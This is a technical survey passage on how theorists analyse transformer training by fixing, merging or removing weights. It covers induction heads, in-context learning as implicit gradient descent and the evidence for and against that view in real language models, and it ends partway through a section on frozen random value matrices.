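# Restricted weight parameterisations in the theory of transformer training

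## Why transformer training is hard to analyse and what a restriction changes

A transformer is a neural network that processes each token in a sequence (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image) using information from the other tokens. Today's large language models are transformers. Their abilities depend on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Researchers who study the theory of transformer training try to prove which weights this process reaches, in what order and how fast.

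Nobody can solve the full equations of transformer training in general. Theorists therefore often study a restricted parameterisation, a transformer in which they have fixed, merged or removed some of the weights, or tied them to a few free parameters, so that they can solve the equations. The unrestricted model has the same architecture but trains all its usual weight matrices from an ordinary random start. A theorem about the restricted model does not automatically hold for the unrestricted one, and much of the work in this field tries to close or measure the gap between them.

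### One layer, written out

The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Write the tokens as vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of length $d$. An attention head compares the token $x_i$ with each token $x_j$ by means of a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Kx_j)^\top (W_Qx_i)}{\tau},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}.$$

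The second formula is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and sum to one, so $p_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. In language models, a mask limits $j$ to the current and earlier positions.

The number $\tau$ is the softmax temperature, and a lower value gives sharper attention. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 before division by $\tau$, they receive 88% and 12% of the attention at $\tau=1$, but 98% and 2% at $\tau=0.5$. Vaswani and colleagues set $\tau=\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, because the dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance entries has variance $d_k$, and they suspected that large scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes. Some papers, including *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026), instead multiply the scores by an inverse temperature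 $\beta=1/\tau$.

A value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$ then determine what the head passes on:

$$h_i = W_O\sum_j p_{ij}\,W_Vx_j .$$

The four matrices enter these formulas only as two products. The scores depend on $W_{KQ}=W_K^\top W_Q$, the key-query matrix, which determines how much each token attends to each other token. The outputs also depend on $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$, the output-value matrix, which determines what an attended token contributes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of small transformers on this split. It also shows that the usual way of combining several heads, which stacks their results and multiplies by one large output matrix, is equivalent to adding the outputs of independent heads.

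After attention comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), $\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0,\cdot)$. It acts on each token separately, so tokens interact only in the attention step. Both steps add their result to what was already there:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i+\sum_{\text{heads}}h_i,\qquad x_i\leftarrow x_i+\mathrm{MLP}(x_i).$$

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a head in one layer can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. Real models also rescale the vectors between steps (layer normalisation), but both Elhage and colleagues' equations and the formulas above omit this.

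### Gradient descent, gradient flow and the population loss

Collect all the weights in one long vector $\theta$ and let $L(\theta)$ be the loss. Gradient descent repeats the step $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta),$$

a differential equation to which the whole toolbox of calculus applies. Time in this equation is the sum of the step sizes, as the derivation in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) makes explicit, so a thousand steps of size 0.01 correspond to ten units of time.

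Small errors can accumulate over a long run, so a theorem about gradient flow needs a further argument before it applies to the discrete steps of gradient descent. The proof in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026) keeps gradient descent close to the flow only for a fixed time, until training enters a region where progress no longer depends on following the flow point by point. The word "dynamics" can confuse newcomers, because in Rigollet's paper it refers to how tokens move from layer to layer through a network with fixed weights, rather than how weights move during training.

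In practice, the loss $L$ is an average over a finite training set, but theorists mostly use the population loss, $L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_\theta(X),y)]$. This is the average over the entire distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $y$, where $f_\theta(X)$ is the model's output and $\ell$ is the error on one example. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) concede that this assumes an infinite data set, but defend it as a major technical simplification that most recent work in the area accepts. The simplification comes partly from symmetry. If rotating all the inputs leaves the distribution unchanged, the population loss has that symmetry exactly, whereas the loss on a finite sample has it only approximately.

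### Why the full equations resist solution

Even one head with nothing else around it shows the trouble. Suppose a single token $x_q$ attends to $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with weights $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Let $\bar x=\sum_j p_jx_j$ be the attention-weighted average, so that the output is $W_OW_V\bar x$, and let $g$ be the direction in which the output should move to lower the loss. For one training example, gradient flow gives

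$$\dot W_O=g\,(W_V\bar x)^\top,\qquad \dot W_V=W_O^\top g\,\bar x^\top,$$

$$\dot W_K=\frac1\tau\sum_j p_jc_j\,(W_Qx_q)\,x_j^\top,\qquad \dot W_Q=\frac1\tau\sum_j p_jc_j\,(W_Kx_j)\,x_q^\top,$$

with $c_j=g^\top W_OW_V(x_j-\bar x)$. The number $c_j$ measures whether token $j$ would help the output more than the average token does, and training raises the scores of tokens for which it is positive.

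The equations in this system are coupled. How fast $W_K$ changes depends on the current $W_Q$, $W_O$ and $W_V$, and how fast those matrices change depends on the attention weights, which $W_K$ helps determine. When $W_OW_V$ is near zero, so is $c_j$, and the attention weights receive almost no training signal until $W_OW_V$ moves away from zero.

The softmax also couples the tokens. Its derivative is $\partial p_j/\partial s_k=p_j(\mathbf 1[j=k]-p_k)$, which *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) writes in matrix form as $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Since the weights must sum to one, raising one token's score takes attention away from all the others. This shifts $\bar x$, which changes every $c_j$.

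In *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyse a system of this kind without merging matrices or dropping the softmax. Their one-layer model detects whether two designated words both occur in a sequence, and its query, key and value matrices are trained together with an MLP layer. Instead of following the matrices directly, they track six families of inner products between transformed words and neurons. They prove that training has two phases. In the first, the MLP layer soon classifies every training example correctly while attention barely changes. In the second, the two evolve together and bring the loss close to zero. The unmerged equations can therefore be analysed, but the proof needs orthogonal word vectors, a linear MLP and irrelevant words that each appear once in the training set. Even here,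 the last layer of weights keeps its random initial signs throughout training.

Depth makes the analysis harder still, because the gradient for an early layer passes through the attention of every later one. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, attribute the limits of earlier theory to the softmax interactions and the coupling across layers. Many papers replace the softmax with a linear approximation, many assume infinite data, and those that keep the softmax study one layer or train one layer at a time. The theorem of Goel et al. avoids all three limits, but it requires a merged key-query matrix, Gaussian data, a fixed final layer and a purpose-built optimiser in place of plain gradient descent.

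### The kinds of restriction

Most of the simplifications in this literature belong to five types, and a single paper often combines several.

| Restriction | Typical form | What it simplifies |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Hold a matrix, or some of its blocks, at a chosen value | Turns a moving factor in the other equations into a constant |
| Merge | Train $W_{KQ}$ or $W_{OV}$ as one matrix | Replaces two coupled equations by one |
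| Remove | Drop the MLP, the value matrix or the softmax | Takes out a nonlinearity or a whole set of weights |
| Tie to a scalar | Make a matrix one free number times a fixed pattern | Turns matrix equations into equations for a few numbers |
| Train in stages | Update one layer while the others stand still | Leaves one set of weights moving at a time |

Some of these choices do not limit what the model can compute. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) fixes the key matrix to the identity, but a free square query matrix can still produce any key-query product by itself. Merging does not limit a single head either, because the scores and outputs depend only on the two products, as *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) confirms. Zhang and colleagues note that almost all theoretical work on transformer optimisation merges the key and query matrices. However,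 models that can compute the same functions can still train differently. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) found that merged and separate weights reach similar losses with different attention patterns.

Other restrictions are based on experiments. Zhang and colleagues first trained a fuller model on their task and saw that several blocks of the weight matrices stayed close to their starting values. They then fixed those blocks at zero, so that attention depends only on token positions and not on token content.

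Removing the softmax gives linear attention, $h_i=W_{OV}\sum_j (x_j^\top W_{KQ}x_i)\,x_j$. This simplifies the dependence on the weights, since the output is now linear in each of the two matrices. The name is slightly misleading, because the output is cubic in the tokens.

A calculation by Goel and colleagues gives an idea of how much can fall away. They keep the softmax but merge the key and query matrices, use one value matrix in place of the output-value pair, leave out the MLP, draw the tokens from a Gaussian distribution and let their number go to infinity. The attention average then becomes a linear function of the attending token. If each token is a single number with variance one, the loss of a one-layer model is a constant plus $\tfrac12(uv-r)^2$, where $u$ is the value weight, $v$ the key-query weight and $r$ the target. Gradient flow reads

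$$\dot u=v\,(r-uv),\qquad \dot v=u\,(r-uv).$$

The exponentials and the competition between tokens are gone. The weights still depend on one another, but this dependence can be written in one line.

### In-context learning and the induction head

Many of these analyses try to explain in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in the prompt to solve a task without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two meanings of the term. In the few-shot sense, a model sees several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and completes a new one. In the broader sense, which they adopt, a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more context. They measure this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

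The best-understood mechanism behind it is the induction head. Take a text that contains the tokens A B and, some way further on, A again; A might be "Mrs" and B "Dalloway". An induction head predicts B, in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at the position of B attends to the token just before it and copies the identity of A into B's residual stream. The position of B now carries the information "the token before me was A".
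2. In a later layer, a head at the second A searches for a position that carries this information, finds B, attends to it and raises the probability of B as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues give the name "induction head" to the second head, but it cannot work without the first. The mechanism needs more than one layer because, in the sequence A B … A, B and the second A have nothing in common until the first head has acted. The rule also works for tokens that never occurred together in training, so it is more than a stored table of word pairs.

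The share of in-context learning that induction heads explain depends on whether it is measured by few-shot accuracy or by token loss. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, where switching heads off reduced the ability, but mostly correlations for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared 12 language models and found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task as a whole. Many of those heads start out as induction heads during training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that switching off function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than switching off induction heads did, while the reverse held for the token-loss measure. A theorem on how induction heads form is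 therefore better evidence about in-context learning as measured by token loss than about few-shot performance.

Theorists like the induction head because it is small enough to write down. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt of item-label pairs followed by one of the items, whose label the model must supply. The two-layer model merges the key and query matrices and has no value matrices or MLP. It contains $28D^2$ weights for vectors of length $D$, or 114,688 at $D=64$. Under the paper's assumptions, 19 numbers describe all these weights, and three of those numbers suffice for the induction head. The first makes each label attend to its item, the second makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third sends that label to the output.

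### Three questions to keep apart

To prove that a restricted form can do a task, it is enough to show that some setting of its weights performs it. This is an existence result and doesn't establish anything about training. Yang and colleagues complain that most results on what transformers can represent rely on weights constructed by hand, which may differ from the weights that training finds.

A transformer can have weights that solve a task even when a given training procedure fails to find them. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) shows this for deciding whether a given symbol occurs in a string of any length. The paper constructs weights for a one-head model that make the loss arbitrarily small. It then proves that one gradient step on the attention weights, starting from uniform attention and followed by the best possible choice of output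 weights, leaves the loss above a fixed constant for at least one symbol. Training succeeds with one step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, then further training of the output weights.

Holding some weights fixed during training keeps a model in the restricted form by construction, so it does not show whether training would preserve that form without the constraint. The informative test is to put the restricted weights into the full architecture, let all the weights train, and check whether the gradient ever points out of the restricted set. If it never does, the set is invariant. For example, two attention heads with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical throughout training.

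Ordinary training starts from random weights, uses finite batches of data and usually runs a more elaborate optimiser than plain gradient descent. Two heads that start with different random weights are outside the set where the heads are equal, and the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect training to move them towards it.

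## Showing that the restricted model can solve the task

An analysis of a restricted transformer usually begins by showing that some choice of the allowed weights solves the task, since there is little point in solving the training equations of a model that cannot. The best-known example is linear regression. The prompt contains examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ with $y_i=Wx_i$ for some unknown matrix $W$, followed by a query $x_{N+1}$. The model must predict $Wx_{N+1}$. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which one layer of linear attention makes the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples.

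### One gradient step in one attention layer

The gradient step here is not the training of the transformer, whose weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt. It is a step on a small linear model with starting weights $W_0$ and loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2$. With step size $\eta$, the step changes the linear model by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

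Each token holds an input and its label, $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$. The construction sets

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I .$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and drop the label, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix produces $W_0x_i-y_i$, the error of the starting model on example $i$. The layer sums over the examples and adds $(0,-\Delta W x_j)$ to token $j$. The query token starts as $(x_{N+1},-W_0x_{N+1})$, so multiplying its label entry by $-1$ after the layer gives the prediction $(W_0+\Delta W)x_{N+1}$.

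Take the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the query 3, $W_0=0$ and $\eta=0.4$.

| Example | Score with the query | Value | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. The output matrix multiplies this by $0.4/2=0.2$, which gives −6, and the change of sign turns it into 6. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction. The gradient at $W=0$ is −5, so the step moves $W$ to 2, and the prediction is $2\times3=6$.

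This is the exact answer because the step size, 0.4, happens to be the inverse of the mean squared input in this prompt, 2.5. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$, the same weights would move $W$ to 4 and predict 12 instead of 6. The layer takes one step of a fixed size, so whether it solves the regression depends on the prompt.

Additional layers can perform further gradient steps because each layer also replaces every example's label with $y_i-\Delta Wx_i$, the residual after the update, and the next layer can take a gradient step on that residual. With $\eta=0.2$, the prediction for the first prompt is 3 after one layer and 4.5 after two.

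The construction assumes that each token contains both an input and its label, but text would present them one after the other. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that an additional attention layer can join them through the kind of copying that an induction head needs. When they trained a two-layer model with inputs and labels in separate tokens, it matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because the first layer did the copying.

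Omitting the softmax also matters. In their experiments, a single softmax head could not match the gradient step. They suggest that the softmax adds an unwanted offset, which a second head can approximately subtract.

Many settings of the weights give the same result, because only the key-query and output-value matrices matter, and multiplying the first by any nonzero number and dividing the second by it changes nothing. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear layer with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, on random regression problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. After they corrected for this scaling, the trained matrices closely matched the constructed ones. Few existence results have such direct support from training. With two or five layers, however, the trained models outperformed plain gradient descent. GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, described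 them much better.

Other constructions solve the same regression task with different algorithms. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* gives weights for gradient descent and for ridge regression, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives weights for masked linear attention that compute the least-squares solution directly. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) obtains that solution using layer normalisation. In some of its experiments, the trained model relied mainly on this mechanism, but a further mechanism improved the fit. An existence proof does not show which solution training will reach. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning on chains, where both efficient and inefficient solutions exist.

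### When the best weights have the same form

A stronger result shows that no other weights in the model do better. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved this for one layer of linear attention with a merged key-query matrix. They draw the $n$ inputs from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, draw the true weight vector from a standard Gaussian, and minimise the population loss. One global minimiser performs a single gradient step from zero with a separate step size for each eigenvector:

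$$a_i=\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

Gradient descent with such direction-dependent steps is called preconditioned gradient descent. As prompts get longer, $a_i$ approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which corrects for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. When prompts are short, the sample gives a poor estimate of the covariance, and the sum in the denominator shortens the steps.

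The one-dimensional case is easy to check. Let the inputs have variance one and let $m$ be the mean squared input in a prompt. A step of size $a$ from zero turns the true slope $w$ into the estimate $amw$, so the expected squared error is proportional to $\mathbb E(1-am)^2$. This is smallest at

$$a=\frac{\mathbb E[m]}{\mathbb E[m^2]}=\frac{n}{n+2},$$

which agrees with the formula. For two examples, the best step size is 0.5. On the prompt $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ with query 3, these optimal weights predict 7.5, further from the truth than the hand-picked weights. They are optimal on average over prompts, within a model that can take only one step.

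*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for one layer of linear attention. Neither optimality result shows that training converges to the minimum. The loss is not convex, even for one layer, so convergence must be proved separately.

For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues can prove less. Most of their results impose a sparse form on every layer, in which the output-value matrix is fixed and acts only on the label, and the key-query matrix acts only on the input. Any weights of this form perform preconditioned gradient descent, one step per layer. With two layers, symmetric matrices and inputs that vary equally in all directions, they show that a global minimiser gives each coordinate its own step size. For an arbitrary number of layers they find critical points, where the gradient vanishes but which need not be minima. The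 loss at these points was close to zero in their three-layer experiments, so they may well be global minima. The two-layer theorem shows optimality only among weights that already implement gradient descent, so it is much weaker evidence that gradient descent is the best algorithm for the architecture than a result covering all weights would be.

### Fixing a matrix at no cost in expressive power

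Some restrictions leave the model able to solve every task it could solve without them. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, which studies attention in the limit of infinitely many heads and layers, fixes the key matrix to the identity. A head with key matrix $K$, query matrix $Q$ and query bias $q$ computes the same attention as a head with the identity key matrix, query matrix $K^\top Q$ and query bias $K^\top q$. The paper uses this restriction to keep attention regular enough in its parameters for the gradient flow to be well defined.

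The bias, by contrast, adds expressive power. Without it, a token at the origin would attend equally to all other tokens for every choice of $Q$. This extra freedom is important for a condition that the paper's convergence theorem depends on. The paper's heads are also more flexible than those of ordinary language models because a square query matrix can have full rank, whereas a head with 64-dimensional keys in a model of width 768 can only produce key-query matrices of rank 64 or less.

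That difference in rank makes the question harder for ordinary multi-head attention. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) ask in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* whether one can set the full query matrix, which stacks the query matrices of all the heads, to the identity. Each head would then use a fixed slice of the token vector as its query. Merging matrices inside each head is not enough to achieve this, because with 12 heads of size 64, the transformations that the heads can move from their queries to their keys have only $12\times64^2=49{,}152$ free numbers in total, while the query matrix has twelve times as many entries.

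Their construction therefore changes the coordinates of the whole residual stream. If $W_Q$ is invertible, replace every token vector $x$ by $\tilde x=W_Qx$. The new vector is itself the old query. The other weights then adapt:

1. The key and value matrices become $W_KW_Q^{-1}$ and $W_VW_Q^{-1}$, so that the layer's keys and values are what they were before.
2. Every other matrix that reads from the stream also absorbs a factor $W_Q^{-1}$, and every matrix that writes to it absorbs a factor $W_Q$.
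3. The token embeddings and the final output matrix change in the same way.

Without layer normalisation, a change of coordinates can remove the query matrix from any one layer without changing the model's outputs. Doing this in all layers is harder because each layer has its own query matrix and would need its own coordinates, but the skip connection around the MLP leaves the coordinates unchanged. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that one can remove every query matrix if this connection is absent or if all layers share the same weights. Layer normalisation breaks the argument because it generally does not commute with a change of coordinates.

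They then trained GPT-style models that meet none of these conditions. The models had 12 different layers, layer normalisation and the usual residual connections around each MLP.

| Model | Non-embedding weights | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.95 million | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller MLP | 77.88 million | 2.955 |
| Standard, smaller width | 79.73 million | 2.956 |
| Identity query matrix | 77.88 million | 2.944 |
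| Identity query matrix, larger MLP | 84.95 million | 2.929 |

The restricted model matched the standard one with 8% fewer weights, and did better when the saved weights went to the MLP. The comparison is not quite even, because Karbevski and Mijoski raised the restricted models' peak learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0016 or 0.0022 but kept the usual rate for the standard models. They also halved the restricted models' attention scores, which would otherwise have been too spread out at the start. They left repeated runs with different random seeds to future work, so a difference of 0.015 in loss may not be robust. The experiment makes it plausible that the restriction does little harm to performance at this scale. It also shows that two models of similar expressive power can need different training settings.

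### When a restriction goes too far

Some restrictions make a task impossible for any model of reasonable size. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves this for one-layer models. The task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. A one-layer model with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can solve it on sequences of length $n$ only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer model can solve it with a constant number of heads, vectors of constant length and about $\log n$ bits of precision.

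The proof turns the model into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know the bit at a position that only he knows. If Alice may send just one message, she needs at least $k$ bits, since any of hers could be the one he wants. Now write a 0 before each of Alice's bits, except for a "?" before the bit that Bob wants, and add another "?" at the end. For the bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob's position 2, the sequence is

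$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

A model that solves the induction task must output 0 at the end, which is the bit Bob wants. In a single layer, the last token's attention output is a ratio of two sums over tokens, and each sum splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. For each head, Alice can send the weighted average of her values and their total attention weight, which takes about $hmp$ bits in total across heads. Bob can then finish the calculation and read his bit. The message must therefore contain at least about $k$ bits, where $k$ is roughly half of $n$. The argument fails with two layers, because the first layer can mix Alice's tokens with Bob's before the second layer compares anything.

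The bound holds for any key, query and value functions, any encoding of positions and any processing of the output, so no choice of weights or MLP avoids it. But it concerns growth with $n$. A single layer with 12 heads, width 768 and 16-bit numbers has $hmp\approx147{,}000$, which is large enough that the bound does not rule out solving the task on 1,000 tokens.

A two-layer transformer can approximate the induction head without many of its usual components. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) do this with one head per layer and no MLP, and they set the first layer's key and query matrices to zero. In place of these matrices, a positional term lowers the attention score by a fixed amount $r$ for each further step back, so the token just before the current one receives at least $1-e^{-r}$ of the attention, or 99.3% at $r=5$. The error of the whole construction shrinks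 like $e^{-r}$ regardless of sequence length. A theorist studying induction can therefore remove these two matrices but still needs the first layer.

A harder version of the task requires the model to match several preceding tokens instead of one. The positional term in each head always favours the nearest token, so Wang and colleagues combine several first-layer heads to pick out the tokens further back. Their error bound shrinks as heads are added, and a number of heads proportional to the number of tokens to be matched is enough for a good approximation. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an additional assumption, that two attention-only layers with one head each cannot represent the task when the model must match four or more tokens. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to deeper models, using a task that applies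 a series of functions in turn.

### The objection from real language models

The regression construction prompted a much broader claim, that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses. Under the universal hypothesis, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in any transformer produced by ordinary pretraining, for any well-defined task. Under the existence hypothesis, some weights make the two equivalent for a given task. They argue that the constructions support only the existence hypothesis.

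von Oswald and colleagues invited the broader reading to some extent. They put forward a general hypothesis about transformers trained on autoregressive tasks, in which a model predicts the next item in a sequence, although they also expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The writer of an early forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, expected from the abstract to learn how GPT does few-shot learning.

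Shen and colleagues first object that the models in the regression experiments were trained only on regression prompts, while language models learn to predict ordinary text. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) answer part of this objection in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. If each training sequence comes from one of several sources, a good predictor has to use the context to work out which one, so some in-context learning follows from next-token prediction alone. This explains why the ability appears, but does not show that the algorithm behind it is gradient descent.

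Another objection is that the constructed weights contain a much larger share of zeros than the weights of LLaMA-7B, an open language model. LLaMA-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers. If inputs and labels each have that length, the constructed key and query matrices each have about 67 million entries, of which only 4,096 are nonzero. More than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices are therefore zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix are. Shen and colleagues found a much lower share of near-zero entries in LLaMA-7B.

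This comparison is weaker than it looks because the share of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all the token vectors and adjusting the weights to match would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero entries without changing the algorithm. A fairer test would use the rank of the key-query matrix, which such a rotation does not change. That test would also be demanding, because a head with 64-dimensional keys could take the gradient step in at most 64 input directions. Covering more directions would require several heads.

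Shen and colleagues note that the factor $\eta/N$ in the output matrix changes with the number of examples and is undefined when there are none. Softmax attention could divide by $N$ because it averages over tokens, but the construction omits the softmax. Shen and colleagues also tracked GPT-J, another open model, through part of its training. Its accuracy from in-context examples stayed nearly constant while its weights kept changing. This rules out a single special setting of the weights, but not a large family of equivalent settings, such as rescaled versions of the construction.

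Their argument from order does not depend on the details of the weights. A gradient step on a batch sums over the examples, so their order makes no difference. In the worked prompt, swapping $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ still gives −30. If in-context learning were equivalent to such a step, order would not affect it either. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across these orders than they did after fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) with methods that process examples in sequence. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent in that model, but an approximate equivalence, or one in which later examples count for more, remains possible.

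They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning directly. On four classification datasets, they either put up to eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 epochs. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and the similarity of the probabilities of the shared tokens. In-context learning differed from fine-tuning on all three measures, and its predictions were closer to those from a reordered prompt than to those of the fine-tuned model.

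However, the regression construction does not fine-tune a language model. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) had already distinguished a gradient step on the model's own weights from a step on a small implicit model inside the forward pass. An early layer cannot carry out the usual fine-tuning step, because the gradient for that layer depends on later layers that the forward pass has not yet reached. They also found that, on most datasets, untrained models scored as high as trained ones on a published measure of similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning. On a second measure, based on attention patterns, the trained model scored clearly higher on some datasets, including one where it scored 0.31 against 0.05.

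Shen and colleagues also tried to test the implicit model by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and again found a gap. They acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models. Their evidence is therefore strong against the claim that prompting works like fine-tuning, but much weaker against the claim that some part of the network performs an implicit gradient step.

Later regression experiments bear on that remaining possibility. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) had earlier found that a standard transformer trained on 20-dimensional problems came close to least squares, with an error of 0.0006 after 40 examples. But close predictions on familiar problems do not show which algorithm a model uses. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer and then changed the distribution of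 the regression targets. The transformer's error rose sharply, while gradient descent remained accurate. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also rejected the least-squares account after out-of-distribution tests. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the error of transformers levelled off at $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent. By contrast, the single linear layer of von Oswald and colleagues had stayed close to gradient descent outside its training distribution too. So even on the same kind of task, training agrees with the construction much more closely for the restricted model than for the full architecture.

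Tests on language models since 2025 mostly count against the universal hypothesis. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared the outputs of attention layers in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models, and found that prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples produced different activations, especially in the middle layers. They then trained models to reproduce the activations from prompting before fine-tuning the models as usual. With four examples of sentiment classification, this raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy from 65% to 90%, compared with 85% for prompting. So there are weights that imitate in-context learning more closely than the weights ordinary fine-tuning produced.

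*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models learned artificial languages better through fine-tuning than through in-context learning, and that repeating examples harmed in-context learning but not fine-tuning. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reported a more favourable result, that in-context learning behaved much like a classifier trained by gradient descent on the same examples. But it also behaved much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the resemblance does not favour gradient descent over looking up similar examples as an explanation.

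The models also differ from one another. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and the rule behind all the examples suggested another. About a third tended to copy the nearby answer, a few showed no clear tendency, and the rest followed the rule. That split would be hard to explain if all pretrained transformers used the same algorithm.

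## Fixing the value vectors, the softmax temperature or the MLP output

Once a theorist knows that a restricted model can solve the task, they choose which weights to hold fixed. Each choice simplifies some equations but rules out some behaviour. For example, attention and the value vectors normally affect each other during training. If the value vectors are fixed, they still affect how attention changes, but attention no longer affects them.

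### Random value matrices

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) study how an induction head forms in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. Their sequences mostly follow the character-pair statistics of a Shakespeare text with 65 different characters. But within each sequence, each of a few trigger characters is always followed by the same character, which is redrawn for every sequence. A model can memorise the ordinary pairs, but it has to find the trigger pairs in the context. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the characters that follow them with over 99% accuracy, while a one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

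To analyse training, Bietti and colleagues freeze all embeddings at random values and set both query matrices to the identity. They also freeze the first layer's value and output matrices and the second layer's value matrix at random values. They train only the two key matrices, the second layer's output matrix and a linear layer that replaces the MLP.

Random value matrices suffice here because the first head only has to mark each token with the identity of the previous one, and the mark can be any vector that later layers can distinguish from the others. In high dimensions, a random matrix maps each token's vector to one that is almost orthogonal to the original and to all the other vectors. With 128 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity is about $1/\sqrt{128}\approx0.09$ in magnitude.

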